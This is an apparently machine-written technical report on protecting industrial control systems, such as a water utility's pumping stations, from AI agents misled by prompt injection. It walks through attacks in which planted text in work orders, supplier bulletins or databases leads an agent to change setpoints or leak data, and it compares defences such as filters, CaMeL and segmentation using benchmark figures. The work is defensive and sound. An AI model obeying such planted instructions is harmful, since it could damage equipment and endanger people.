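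*Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), a US government warning from NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, supports this view. It describes attackers who search the internet for exposed PLCs with outdated software or poor protection. The attackers use AI to help write their attack scripts, but they still get in through default or minimal passwords. The agencies judge that the attackers are probably studying their targets and preparing for later disruption. They recommend installing security updates, removing PLCs from the internet, strengthening access controls and monitoring traffic, but give no advice about planted text.

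Benny Czarny, chief executive of the security company OPSWAT, drew the same conclusion in Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026). He accepts that AI makes the problem more urgent but argues that the main remedy is to deny attackers any path to the critical system. OPSWAT sells products for that purpose, but the incidents in the table support his argument.

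*Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (FBI, 5 December 2026) supports the objection only in part. It mostly concerns exposed systems and stolen credentials. ("Super Intelligence" is the US government's required term for AI.) Since at least October, attackers have used largely automated tools against organisations in several critical infrastructure sectors. Skinner (2026) reports in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that CISA had responded to "numerous" such attacks. The technical signs the FBI lists come from websites, login pages and cloud services, so they are not evidence of a wave of attacks on PLCs.

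In the same warning, the FBI notes that attackers can use prompt injection, hiding instructions in emails, suppliers' invoices and customer tickets that an organisation's own AI tools read. It wants any such tool to be designed so that it cannot change records or system settings without human validation. The FBI does not report such an attack at a plant, but its rule would cover an assistant that reads the duty inbox and sets the pump's speed.

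The two warnings fit together once the utility separates two decisions. One is what to repair first in the plant it already has, and the incidents clearly favour exposed devices and weak passwords. The other is whether to add an agent, which creates a path that doesn't yet exist. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why the answer to one does not settle the other. If an attacker has a 10% chance each year of getting in through an exposed PLC and a 1% chance of succeeding through an agent, and the two are independent, the combined chance is

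1 − (0.90 × 0.99) = 10.9%.

The agent adds little to this plant's risk, and money spent on protecting the agent would be better spent on the PLC. If the utility fixes the PLC and reduces that risk to 0.1%, adding the agent raises the total from 0.1% to about 1.1%, or 11 times as high. The objection is therefore weaker at plants that have followed the agencies' advice than at badly protected ones.

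Securing exposed devices would not keep planted text from reaching the agent, because the text arrives in an email or work order that the utility means to receive. Several of the warning signs in the Siemens advisory would also be missing. In it, NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA tell operators to look for connections from unapproved computers or unexpected countries, and for changes with no matching work order. A misled agent would connect from an approved computer, and if a contractor's work order had misled it, that work order would be on file.

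Some repairs help against both kinds of attack. A limit inside the PLC on how fast a pump may run applies to both an intruder and an agent. The agent's account also needs protection, since the FBI reports that attackers are taking over accounts that belong to programs rather than people. It recommends short-lived credentials that permit only a particular task. Dividing the network, which the Siemens advisory also calls for, limits what an agent can reach, provided that the division separates the agent from the equipment it could damage.

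### Ranking the values an agent can write

A list of writable tags does not show which ones matter most. Two tags may both be called "fan speed" when one fan cools an office and the other removes toxic vapour from a laboratory. The utility can rank the tags by the worst credible outcome of changing each one, how quickly the harm would develop and whether anyone could undo it. At this stage, it can leave out the chance of an attack and assume, as David C of the NCSC advises, that an outsider controls every tool the agent has.

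For each value, an engineer who knows the process could work through five steps:

1. Find the full range of values that the tool accepts, which may be much wider than the range operators normally use.
2. Consider the highest and lowest values, a sudden change between them, and a value that stays wrong until somebody notices.
3. Follow the effect until something stops it. Count a protective device only if the agent cannot change it and it acts before harm begins.
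4. Estimate the time before harm begins, and compare it with the time that staff need to notice the change, reach the equipment and correct it.
5. Decide what would remain wrong after someone restored the old value.

The answers can go on a three-point scale.

| Score | Worst credible outcome | Speed | Undoing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Injury or death | Harm comes before staff can respond | Impossible |
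| 2 | Damaged equipment or lost service | Staff have little time to spare | Requires repair or clean-up |
| 1 | Discomfort, wasted energy or lost work | Staff have ample time | Restoring the old value is enough |

The utility should rank values by outcome, breaking ties by speed and then by reversibility. Multiplying the three scores would be misleading. A slow process that could eventually kill someone would score 3 × 1 × 3 = 9, while a pump that breaks within minutes would score 2 × 3 × 2 = 12. The pump would rank higher only because the utility had assumed someone would notice the slower danger in time.

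The pumping station's speed score depends on how quickly the tank would overflow or run empty. The time until it overflows is its spare volume divided by the rate at which water accumulates. Suppose the tank holds 500 cubic metres and contains 400. If the pump runs at full speed and adds 50 cubic metres an hour more than customers use, the tank overflows in 100 ÷ 50 = 2 hours. If the pump stops and customers use 40 cubic metres an hour, the tank is empty in 400 ÷ 40 = 10 hours. An operator at the SCADA screen has ample time to respond to either. At night, an operator who has to wake up and drive for an hour has little time left to prevent the overflow.

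The table applies the method to the pumping station, a building's ventilation and a laboratory heater. The scores are only examples, and a real site would have to work out its own.

| Value the agent can write | Worst credible outcome | Time before harm | Outcome, speed, undoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature of a heater holding flammable solvent | Fire | Minutes | 3, 3, 3 |
| Speed of a laboratory's exhaust fan | People breathe toxic vapour | Minutes | 3, 3, 3 |
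| Tank's high-level alarm threshold | An overflow that nobody notices | Hours, but without warning | 2, 3, 2 |
| Position of a fresh-air damper in freezing weather | A burst heating coil and a flooded plant room | Under an hour | 2, 3, 2 |
| Pump speed at night | An overflow, or loss of water pressure | 2 to 10 hours | 2, 2, 2 |
| Pump speed with an operator on duty | The same | 2 to 10 hours | 2, 1, 2 |
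| Temperature of a heater holding samples in water | Ruined samples | Minutes | 1, 3, 3 |
| Office temperature | Discomfort | An hour or more | 1, 1, 1 |

The two heater rows describe the same device with different contents. A laboratory that switches from water to solvent needs a new ranking, even though the tag and the agent's permissions have not changed. A separate cut-out could move the solvent heater down the table, but only if it trips before the solvent gets dangerously hot. A cut-out that protects the heater's own parts may act too late, like the trip in the simulated heater in *PLCBench*.

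The pump's scores apply only if its motor drive limits how quickly the speed can change. Without that limit, a sudden stop could send a pressure surge through the pipes in seconds, and the pump would score 3 for speed even with an operator on duty. A wrong alarm threshold does no damage by itself, but it ranks above pump speed because it removes the warning that makes a slow overflow manageable. If an agent can write both values, the pair should get the higher of the two rankings. *PLCBench* gives another reason to examine values together. In one simulated process, the protective logic controlled the level but left the heater on, and both level and temperature stayed in the harmful range in 19 of the 34 runs with a relevant write.

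The damage also depends on how many sites a wrong command affects. The Polish grid could have lost all 30 wind and solar farms at once. A small utility may have only one person on call. If the assistant set a wrong speed at 20 stations on the same night, and each visit took an hour, that person could reach only two before the tanks began to overflow.

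## Placing the agent on the network

An assistant can set a wrong pump speed at 20 stations only if the network carries its commands to all 20. If a utility's one on-call employee can reach only two stations before the tanks overflow, the utility might prefer a network that carries the assistant's commands to only two. This is called segmentation, which means dividing a network into parts and restricting what can pass between them. Planted text can't add a route to the network, whatever it contains and whichever model reads it, so the utility can limit the damage without knowing how often such text manipulates the model.

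### Zones and conduits

IEC 62443, a series of International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standards for securing industrial control systems, describes segmentation in terms of zones and conduits. The IEC describes a zone as a set of assets grouped by their risk. The International Society of Automation (ISA, 2020) defines a conduit as a group of communication channels that connect two or more zones and have the same security requirements. In practice, a conduit is usually a firewall or a one-way gateway.

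The part of the standard that deals with risk assessment gives the owner five tasks:

1. Define the system, including where it ends.
2. Divide it into zones and conduits.
3. Assess the risk of each zone and conduit.
4. Set a target security level for each.
5. Write down the resulting security requirements.

*A Cross-Domain TARA-to-NAC Rule Mapping Methodology* (2026) points out that a target level does not specify which firewall rules to write, and cites earlier research that found little guidance on building conduits. The utility has to work out the rules from its own list of the traffic that needs to pass. For the pumping stations, the rules might look like this.

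| Conduit | What the firewall lets through |
|---|---|
| Office to DMZ | Queries to a copy of the historian |
| Control centre to DMZ | Tank levels and alarms, outwards only |
| Control centre to each station | Readings outwards, pump speeds inwards |
| Station to station | Nothing |

Under these rules, nothing in the office has a route to a PLC.

Zones need not match the levels of the Purdue model, which sorts equipment by function. Two PLCs at level 1 may belong in separate zones if one controls equipment that could flood a street and the other runs a fountain. *Cybersecurity in Power Grids* (2026), a review of standards for electricity networks, treats the Purdue model as only a baseline because cloud services now cut across its levels. It gives the example of companies that manage many small generators over the internet and bypass the traditional network boundaries. An agent that calls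 a cloud model from inside a control network also bypasses them. Under IEC 62443, the agent's connection to the model is a conduit and needs its own risk assessment.

NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (SP 800-82 Revision 3, 2023) advises owners to permit connections only between adjacent levels, so a computer at level 4 could not communicate directly with equipment at levels 0 to 2. NIST also suggests making the rules for outbound traffic as strict as those for inbound traffic, although practice varies widely. This matters for an agent that sends plant data to a cloud model, because a firewall that blocks unauthorized inbound traffic may still allow almost any outbound traffic.

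Firewalls between zones do not limit movement within a zone. If all 20 stations share a zone, a device at any of them may be able to send commands to the other 19. Microsegmentation addresses this by applying rules to individual devices, so that a sensor, for example, can communicate only with its own controller. Some equipment can also restrict reading and writing for individual tags.

The utility could size its zones by how much its staff can fix in time. If each assistant can reach only two stations, the on-call employee can visit both before the tanks overflow. But this limit would not be enough if ten assistants all read the same supplier's bulletin, because one planted text could mislead them all on the same night. The utility would also have to separate the sources they read.

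### The DMZ, the jump host and the data diode

A DMZ works as a buffer because connections end there. Office software contacts a server in the DMZ, and that server communicates separately with the control network. The UK's NCSC (2026) and seven partner agencies describe a typical arrangement in *Secure Connectivity Principles for Operational Technology (OT)*. The plant copies data one way from its historian to a second one in the DMZ, and office systems query the copy through an interface that checks who is asking. An assistant could read tank levels from that copy without connecting to the control network.

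Sometimes an outsider has to reach the equipment, usually a supplier making a repair. The agencies recommend a brokered connection, in which the supplier connects to an intermediary in the DMZ that relays the session to the equipment. For people, the intermediary is often a jump host, a hardened computer that is the only entrance for remote access. It can require a password and a second proof of identity for old equipment that has no login of its own, and it can record each session. These checks give less assurance when an engineer logs in and then starts an agent inside the session, because the jump host has confirmed the engineer's identity but the agent is choosing the commands.

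The NCSC also wants every connection to start from inside the control network, which leaves outsiders no open port to find. This limits who can connect, but the replies can still carry commands into the network. If software at the pumping station requests its next action from a cloud model, the reply can be a new pump speed, and the firewall will log an ordinary outbound connection.

A data diode is a hardware link that can carry data in only one direction, so nobody can open a return path by changing a setting. NIST gives the example of a diode between levels 2 and 3, which protects the equipment below from problems in the levels above. The receiving side cannot acknowledge data or request a lost reading again, so software on the plant's side has to gather the data and push it out. For less critical sites, the NCSC accepts one-way protocols and firewall policy as a simpler alternative, but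 a configuration mistake could let traffic back in.

According to the NCSC, a data diode guarantees the direction of data flow but does not check the content. If a diode points inwards to bring suppliers' bulletins to an assistant in the control network, it would deliver planted text as reliably as genuine warnings. The NCSC also calls it an "anti-pattern" to install one diode in each direction and let software on the trusted side combine them into a two-way connection. A supplier could truthfully say that such a product contains data diodes, so a buyer should ask which way each one points.

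### Zero trust in a plant

The obvious weakness of segmentation is that anything already inside a zone is trusted by default. A zero-trust system instead checks each request against the requester's identity, the circumstances and the risk, and its designers assume that an intruder has already got in.

*Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (CISA et al., 2026) warns that applying zero trust to operational technology exactly as in an office network is "neither reasonable nor feasible". Many old controllers cannot verify who is contacting them. An extra check may delay a message that has to arrive on time, and locking out an operator in an emergency is dangerous. The paper therefore recommends that plants keep short-lived, strictly audited emergency accounts that bypass the normal controls. NIST suggests using zero trust where the equipment supports it, typically from level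 3 upwards and in the DMZ. An agent would normally connect there too, so a gateway in front of the PLCs can perform the checks that the PLCs cannot.

Permissions for individual tags are especially useful for an agent. The utility could let the assistant change the pump's speed but not the tank's high-level alarm threshold.

CISA also recommends just-in-time access, which opens a privileged route only when someone needs it and closes it soon afterwards. Plants already use this to confine suppliers to agreed maintenance windows. It works less well if the agent requests the route, because an agent that has accepted a planted instruction will request access just as it would for a real task. If an operator instead opens the route for an hour to make a planned change, planted text can change the pump only during that hour.

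Better identity checks do not solve the underlying problem, because a misled assistant still has valid credentials and will pass them every time.

### Pushing data out

In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners to prefer "push-based or brokered architectures" that move the necessary data out of the control network. The plant selects and sends the data, so the AI system has no standing access to that network. Where data has to cross into the business network, the agencies recommend one-way transfer through a staging buffer, where staff can audit it. The aim is to keep the AI system from becoming a permanent route into the plant. NSA (2025) listed this approach among the key mitigations when it announced the guidance, but qualified it with "where appropriate".

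The NCSC goes further and wants monitoring, analytics and business systems to have no direct control over equipment, so that no single system can both interpret plant data and issue commands. An assistant that studies tank levels and also sets the pump's speed does both.

*A Deployment-Oriented and Resource-Efficient Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Explainable DDoS Detection* (2026) describes the same separation for a different kind of AI system, one that detects attempts to overwhelm a plant's network with traffic. The detector sits beside a switch in the DMZ and receives a copy of all passing traffic. It can raise an alert, but it has no path for writing to a controller and cannot delay a control message. According to the paper, an automatic response to its alerts would need a separate hazard assessment. An assistant that starts out reading exported data also needs a separate assessment if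 it is later given a tool for acting on that data.

The assistant loses more of its usefulness when the process changes faster. Suppose the utility exports readings every 15 minutes, and the pump adds 50 cubic metres an hour more than customers use. Between exports, a 500-cubic-metre tank gains 50 × 0.25 = 12.5 cubic metres, or 2.5% of its capacity. The assistant can still give useful advice about the next few hours with readings that old. But a 15-minute-old reading is useless for a laboratory heater that can become dangerous within minutes.

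Exporting data carries its own risk. CISA and ASD's ACSC point out that a central store of operational data can help an attacker plan more precise damage, and that network diagrams and control logic stay valuable for years. The utility should export tank levels and alarms without adding the engineering files just because they might be useful to an assistant.

### Three places for the assistant

The utility has three realistic options. It can keep the assistant outside the control network, where it works from exported data. It can put the assistant in the DMZ, where it sends requests to a broker, a program that relays only certain kinds of request to the plant. Or it can install the assistant inside the control network and let it call a cloud model.

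| | Outside, on exported data | In the DMZ, with a broker | Inside, calling a cloud model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an injected instruction could reach | The exported data, office tools and the operator's judgement | Any request the broker relays, and perhaps other servers in the DMZ | Every value the assistant's tools can write, and perhaps every device in the zone |
| What the utility loses | All direct control, and readings between exports | Requests that nobody planned for, and all access when the broker is down | Little in normal operation, but the whole assistant when the internet link fails |
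| What it has to run | A one-way link and a second historian | A broker to build, update and monitor | An internet route out of the control network, and a way to work without it |

Suppose a contractor's work order contains a planted instruction to run the pump at full speed, and the assistant accepts it.

Outside the control network, the assistant has no tool for changing the speed and no route to the PLC. But segmenting the plant network doesn't stop it from misusing the tools it has in the office. If it can send email, it might leak the exported data, and if it can raise work orders, it might send someone to the wrong pump.

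If the assistant is in the DMZ and the broker relays only readings, the pump keeps its speed. If the broker also relays speed changes for one station, that station's pump speeds up and the other 19 are unaffected. The "perhaps" in the table applies to assistants that can run programs or open their own network connections. Such an assistant might reach neighbouring servers in the DMZ, including the jump host, so it needs a separate segment there.

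An assistant inside the control network whose only write tool sets the pump's speed can likewise change nothing else. One that can run its own programs can send commands to any PLC in the zone that does not authenticate the sender, and many do not. Because software inside the control network turns the cloud model's text into commands, the company that hosts the model and anyone who can influence its answers have an indirect path to the pump.

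Running the model on a computer inside the plant would remove the internet route but not the work orders and bulletins, which somebody would still have to import for the assistant to be of much use. The utility would also have to buy and maintain the hardware.

Neither agency guidance nor research gives a reliable price for any of these options, but one experiment suggests that an intermediary adds little computing load. *Secure Data Bridging in Industry 4.0* (Sain, Rosenstatter and colleagues, 2026) describes a test network built for a simulated plastics factory. The network has four zones: the office, the DMZ, the shop floor, and a zone for old and insecure devices. A single firewalled conduit joins each zone to the rest. The office zone contains an AI assistant from a separate project. In the zone for old devices, a server collects readings from equipment with no security features and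 makes them available to the rest of the plant over OPC UA, with encryption and access control.

Passing through this server took less than 2.6 milliseconds in total. The server used between 6 and 19 mebibytes of memory and about 1% to 3% of the processor. A language model usually needs seconds to answer, so nobody would notice the delay. However, the test covers only translation and secure access, not a broker that has to decide which of an agent's requests to relay. For a small utility, the greater expense is likely to be the hours spent keeping the rules and software up to date. NIST's *Security Segmentation Small Manufacturing* (2023) is written for managers at small firms with the same problem who want a cost-effective approach.

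While an operator is on duty, the outside placement provides most of what the pumping station needs. If the utility insists on letting the assistant act at night, the DMZ is the better place, with a broker that relays speed changes for as few stations as possible. The inside placement seems to offer no further benefit, because the broker can deliver the same speed change and its few milliseconds of delay don't matter for a tank that takes hours to fill.

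The NCSC's advice on isolation also counts against letting an assistant run stations through a cloud model. The agencies want plants to be able to cut themselves off from outside networks when a supplier or a connected system is compromised, and to ask before adding any connection whether it will make this harder. Disconnecting an office assistant doesn't affect the pumps, but an assistant that has run stations through a cloud model for a year may be hard to disconnect because nobody on the night shift remembers how to do its work.

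### Why a firewall passes a misled agent's commands

A simple firewall checks where a message comes from, where it is going and which protocol it uses. More advanced firewalls also examine the message's contents, which is called deep packet inspection, and can distinguish a request to read a value from a request to write one. The utility could use such a firewall to block all writes from the assistant, whatever tools its MCP server offers. This is worth doing even if the assistant is supposedly read-only, because an engineer might later enable the wrong tool. If the traffic is encrypted, the firewall has to decrypt it first, so an attacker who takes over the firewall can read and alter all of it.

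Once the utility permits the assistant to write, the firewall loses most of its value against planted text. Suppose the assistant sets the pump to 80% on Monday because demand is high, and again on Tuesday because a contractor's note misled it. Both commands have the same sender, destination, tag and value. The difference is in the work order the assistant read beforehand, which never passes through that firewall. Segmentation limits how many pumps the assistant can reach, but it can't establish why the assistant is changing one. Even rules about acceptable speeds, which belong in a separate check on each command, would have to allow an ordinary value like 80%.

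A one-way link has a different gap. It blocks every command to the plant, but an operator can still act on the assistant's advice. If planted text led the assistant to recommend stopping the pump and the operator did so, the tank in the earlier example would be empty in ten hours, even though the link had worked perfectly.

An operator who relays information between the assistant and the control system provides some protection that an automatic connection would not. The SCADA screen gets its readings from the control network, and an assistant outside that network cannot alter them, so the operator can easily check a claim about the tank level. A claim about the pump's condition may be harder to check. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend training staff to test an AI system's output against other evidence, such as vibration and temperature sensors or their own senses. These checks take time, and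 a busy operator may skip them after the assistant has been right for several months.

One-way links also transmit false readings. NIST notes that many sensors and actuators at level 0 cannot prove their identity, so someone with access to their connection may be able to alter or replay their data. If the tank sensor sends a false level, the historian, its copy in the DMZ and the assistant will all have the same wrong value. NIST suggests a separate monitoring network for sensors in the most critical processes, which would give the operator a second source for comparison.

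### How the separation breaks down

Many plants that look well segmented on a diagram have connections the diagram leaves out. CISA lists bridged air gaps, misconfigured networks and overly permissive access rules among the causes. The NCSC adds radio links, which may be missing from drawings even though their signals reach beyond the site fence.

**Shared credentials** let an account cross a boundary that the firewall protects. Intruders in an office network often steal its usernames and passwords, and if these also work in the plant, the intruders can log in there as if they were legitimate users. CISA advises keeping the two identity systems entirely separate. Control rooms also tend to have one login for the whole shift, since an operator must be able to act at once. An AI assistant that uses this login gets every permission the shift has, and its commands look like the operators' in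 the log. CISA and ASD's ACSC want the AI system's identity in the logs to differ from that of any person or ordinary machine.

**A laptop joined to two networks** is a conduit between them with no firewall. The NCSC gives the example of an infected laptop that spreads malware when someone connects it to a production network. An AI assistant on a laptop could do harm without malware, by reading an email containing injected instructions over the office connection and then changing a setpoint over the plant connection. Each action looks normal on its own. The NCSC's "browse down" rule would exclude such a laptop, because it requires an administrator's device to be at least as trustworthy as the system it manages, and a computer that opens messages from strangers does not meet that standard.

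**A supplier's remote access** often reaches further than the supplier's own equipment. The NCSC warns that on an undivided network, a contractor who connects through a VPN (an encrypted link) to service one machine may be able to reach all the others. If the contractor's engineers use agents for support work, the utility has an agent on its network that it never approved and whose inputs it cannot list. A single jump host for all suppliers, opened only for agreed visits, would confine that agent to one machine for a few hours. The contract could also require suppliers to disclose any agent they use.

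**Building systems on the office network** give an AI office assistant a direct route to physical equipment. Many buildings use BACnet, a common protocol for heating, ventilation and lighting, and the security of its ordinary version for IP networks depends on careful segmentation. In *Security and Human-Centered Assessment of BACnet-Controlled DALI Infrastructure*, Verush (2026) examined a controller in a teaching set-up in Switzerland and found that it offered services for changing values and restarting the device.

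In one authorised test there, the controller accepted a new lighting level, but a higher-priority command was already active, and under BACnet the higher-priority command takes effect. A building owner could use this rule to let commands from staff and safety functions override an agent's, provided the agent cannot choose its own priority. BACnet Secure Connect, a newer version, adds encryption, which protects against eavesdroppers and impostors but does not stop a misled agent from sending commands.

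**Laboratory instruments on a campus network** combine several of these problems. An instrument may last for decades and depend on software that runs only on an old operating system. The NCSC regards even up-to-date software as obsolete if the system beneath it is obsolete, and says owners should treat such products as untrusted and never use them to enforce security. Putting the MCP server on the computer beside the instrument is convenient because that computer already has the right drivers, but if it is obsolete, any limits on the agent's commands would depend on the least secure machine in the room. It is better to isolate the instrument and its computer from the campus network in their own zone and put the MCP server on a maintained gateway at the zone's edge.

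## Separating what the agent reads from what it can trigger

A firewall can't detect whether the assistant set the pump to 80% because demand was high or because a contractor's note misled it. The software around the model is better placed to detect this because it handles both the note and the command. The simplest measures are prompting or training the model to ignore planted instructions. Stronger designs limit what can happen when the model obeys them anyway.

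### Warnings, filters and trained resistance

An agent's developer can add a warning to the prompt, repeat the user's request after each retrieved document, or mark where untrusted text begins and ends. A filter, which is a separate program and often a small language model, can inspect retrieved text and block anything that looks like an injected instruction. The model's developer can also train the model to resist such instructions.

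*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared these defences on 60 simulated tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life, with 560 attack cases. Every row in the table uses GPT-4o except the last, which uses a version of Llama 3.3 that Meta trained to resist injection.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 56% | 38% |
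| Repeating the user's request | 63% | 56% | 31% |
| Marking untrusted text | 55% | 52% | 28% |
| PromptGuard2 (filter) | 60% | 21% | 27% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 10% | 1% | 2% |
| ProtectAI (filter) | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Meta SecAlign (trained model) | 55% | 53% | 9% |

The changes to the prompt did not reduce the number of completed tasks, but most of the successful attacks still worked. The two strict filters stopped nearly all attacks but also kept the agent from completing nearly all of its tasks. Every task included a legitimate instruction from a third party, such as a login request on a checkout page, and the filters could not distinguish these instructions from malicious ones. Filters in an industrial plant would have the same problem, because bulletins and work orders consist largely of instructions.

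A filter that blocks familiar attacks may miss new ones. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten defences against an automated attacker that had six rounds to revise its text and learned only whether its attempts had worked. With PIGuard protecting GPT-4o-mini, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 28.0%.

Ma and colleagues also found that the user's request affects the risk. With no defence, a fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user left the choice of action to outside text, and at most 63.9% when the request was more precise. An operator should therefore ask the assistant to "apply the speed limit in this bulletin" rather than "do what this bulletin says".

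Training models to resist injection gave the best balance of security and usefulness in the *AgentDyn* comparison, but its benefit depends on the test. Attacks on the trained model, Meta SecAlign, succeeded in 1.9% of cases on an older benchmark, AgentDojo, and in 9.0% on *AgentDyn*. Such training is worth having because it reduces usefulness only slightly, but like warnings and filters it does not guarantee protection, so the utility still has to plan for attacks that succeed.

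### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a quick test of whether an agent's design is too permissive. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It can process untrustworthy input.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should work only under supervision, such as human approval. The utility's original plan gives the pumping-station assistant all three. The utility could stop it from reading outsiders' text, limit it to giving advice, or connect it to a simulated pump instead of the real one.

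An office agent can often change something without touching a sensitive system, for example by filling in a form on a public website. But permission to set a pump's speed in a plant gives an agent both access to a sensitive system and the ability to change it. The rule for plants is therefore simpler: an agent that reads outsiders' text should not write to equipment unsupervised.

Meta's rule allows an agent to start again in a new session with an empty context. This helps only if no untrusted text carries over. An assistant that saves notes on a contractor's work order and reads them in the next session does not start with an empty context. Meta gives no measurements for the rule and warns that it does not protect against hallucinations, ordinary mistakes or excessive privileges.

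### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the stricter principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can meet this standard with today's models, so each of their six patterns gives up some flexibility.

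| Pattern | How it restricts the agent | What it costs | What an outsider's text can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from fixed commands and never sees the results | It cannot use retrieved documents | Nothing, unless someone pastes it into the request |
| Plan, then execute | The model lists its tool calls before reading anything | It cannot add a step later | Change the values in those calls |
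| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | It loses detail | Falsify the answer for that document |
| Dual model | A planning model directs a reader without tools and never sees the text it returns | Planning is harder | Change the values that the reader returns |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a complete program first | The program must anticipate every case | Change the values that the program handles |
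| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's request once the model has turned it into a query | Later steps lose the original wording | Affect the first query, if pasted into the request |

The researchers worked through ten case studies, including an email assistant and a customer service chatbot, but none involved industrial equipment. They compared the designs by reasoning and did not measure attack success rates. The patterns differ in what they protect. A fixed plan prevents planted text from adding an action, but if the plan is to email a schedule to a manager, an altered calendar entry can still change what the email says.

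### How CaMeL fixes the plan in advance

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It combines a dual model with a program written in advance, and also tracks where each value came from. Suppose an operator asks the assistant to apply any new speed limit in the latest supplier's bulletin. A CaMeL version would work like this:

1. A planning model sees the operator's request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the bulletin. It writes a short program that fetches the bulletin, finds the speed limit, compares it with the present speed and lowers the speed if necessary.
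2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and stores the bulletin where the planning model cannot see it.
3. A second model, with no tools, reads the bulletin and returns the speed limit to the interpreter.
4. The interpreter records that this number came from the bulletin. Before each tool call, it checks the origins of the values against the owner's policy, which might allow a supplier's number to lower the speed but never to raise it.

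If the bulletin contains a planted instruction to change the tank's alarm threshold, the second model may follow it, but the program has no step that changes the threshold. This guarantee, called control-flow integrity, holds however persuasive the text is, because the model that chooses the actions never reads it.

The drawback is that the planning model's plan must cover every situation in advance. Engineers also have to document the output format of every tool, because the model needs it before receiving any output. At a plant, this documentation would include the units and possible error values of each tag.

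### What CaMeL costs in completed work

CaMeL completed none of the *AgentDyn* tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison, and no attack succeeded either. The result is extreme because Li and colleagues designed every task so that the agent would have to discover some of the necessary steps along the way, which is true of only 6 of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo. In tests by Ma and colleagues, who used AgentDojo for their main results, CaMeL was the most effective defence overall but reduced task completion more than any other defence on four of the five models.

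*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest thing to an industrial trial. The test used AssetOpsBench, a set of equipment-management tasks in which a coordinating agent delegates work to four specialists. One task was to list the chiller sensors that might reveal an overheating compressor. The test covered the 112 tasks left after removing those that no agent could complete as written. It used recorded data and included no attacks.

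| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% |

The average loss was 21.6 percentage points overall and 13.4 for the two strongest models. Peters-Gill and colleagues conclude that more capable models tend to cope better with the restrictions. The trend is loose, since Claude Fable 5 lost more than GPT-4.1.

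When a specialist could not find data for the requested machine or period, it sometimes returned data for a similar one, and the program carried on because its author had never seen the answer. This failure would matter a great deal in a plant, so a program for the pumping station should check the tag name and time of each reading before using it.

Two searches found no published trial of such a design on live controllers. CaMeL would probably suit the pumping station's routine work, because reading a level and adjusting a speed takes the same few steps each time. It would not suit diagnosing a strange noise, because each finding determines where to look next.

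An agent can operate some old SCADA software only through its screens. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, adapted the design to agents that click and type. Their planning model writes a branching program for everything the screen might show, and about half of the program's steps are fallbacks that never run. This version retained up to 57% of leading models' performance on ordinary office software.

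Simplifying CaMeL may remove its benefit. *INFUSE* (2026) describes a test of a version that kept only a fixed policy derived from the user's request and a gate that applied the policy to computer commands. The attack success rate barely changed, and the only defence added in that part of the study that measurably helped was a model trained to resist attacks. The researchers limit this finding to their own adaptations, which left out CaMeL's interpreter and its separate reading model. A buyer should ask which of these parts a "CaMeL-style" product contains.

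### When one agent passes text to another

CaMeL's guarantee applies to a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three CaMeL agents and planted an instruction in a database that one agent read. The coordinating agent correctly treated the database text as data, but included it in its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed private information to an outsider. The calendar attack on Gemini crossed between agents in a similar way.

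The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, divides each request into two compartments, one for instructions and one for data. The interpreter blocks any tool output from entering the instructions. In a simulated office test with 949 attack cases per model, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL.

Most of that improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without CaMeL, no attack succeeded against GPT-5.5, and attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5 in 1.5% of cases. Because the attacks did not adapt to the model, the test cannot show how much CaMeL would help a new model facing a persistent attacker. The main reason to use CaMeL with such a model is the guarantee it provides.

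At the pumping station, the electricity supplier's agent should send the assistant its price forecast as numbers in a data compartment. If the two agents exchange ordinary sentences instead, the assistant's own protection may not help.

### Tracking where each value came from

A fixed plan determines which tools the assistant calls, but not the values it passes to them. CaMeL's data policies are meant to control those values, but both Peters-Gill and Foerster ran their tests without these policies. The results above therefore provide little evidence of how well such policies would work.

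*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out that CaMeL's tracking can miss a dependence when the program skips a step. For example, a program might start with a trusted speed of 80% and lower it only if the bulletin mentions a fault. If the bulletin mentions none, the speed stays at 80% and keeps its "trusted" label, even though it depended on the bulletin.

Sequeira, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, use tracking without fixing the plan. Their system learns from records of an agent's earlier runs and checks each new action in up to three stages:

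1. A classifier looks at the sequence of actions and the source of each value, without interpreting the retrieved text. It allows the action, blocks it or passes it on as ambiguous.
2. A lookup allows an ambiguous action if its sensitive values appeared in earlier legitimate runs and come from a trusted source this time.
3. A language model judges the remaining cases by comparing the action with the user's request and a short excerpt of the retrieved text.

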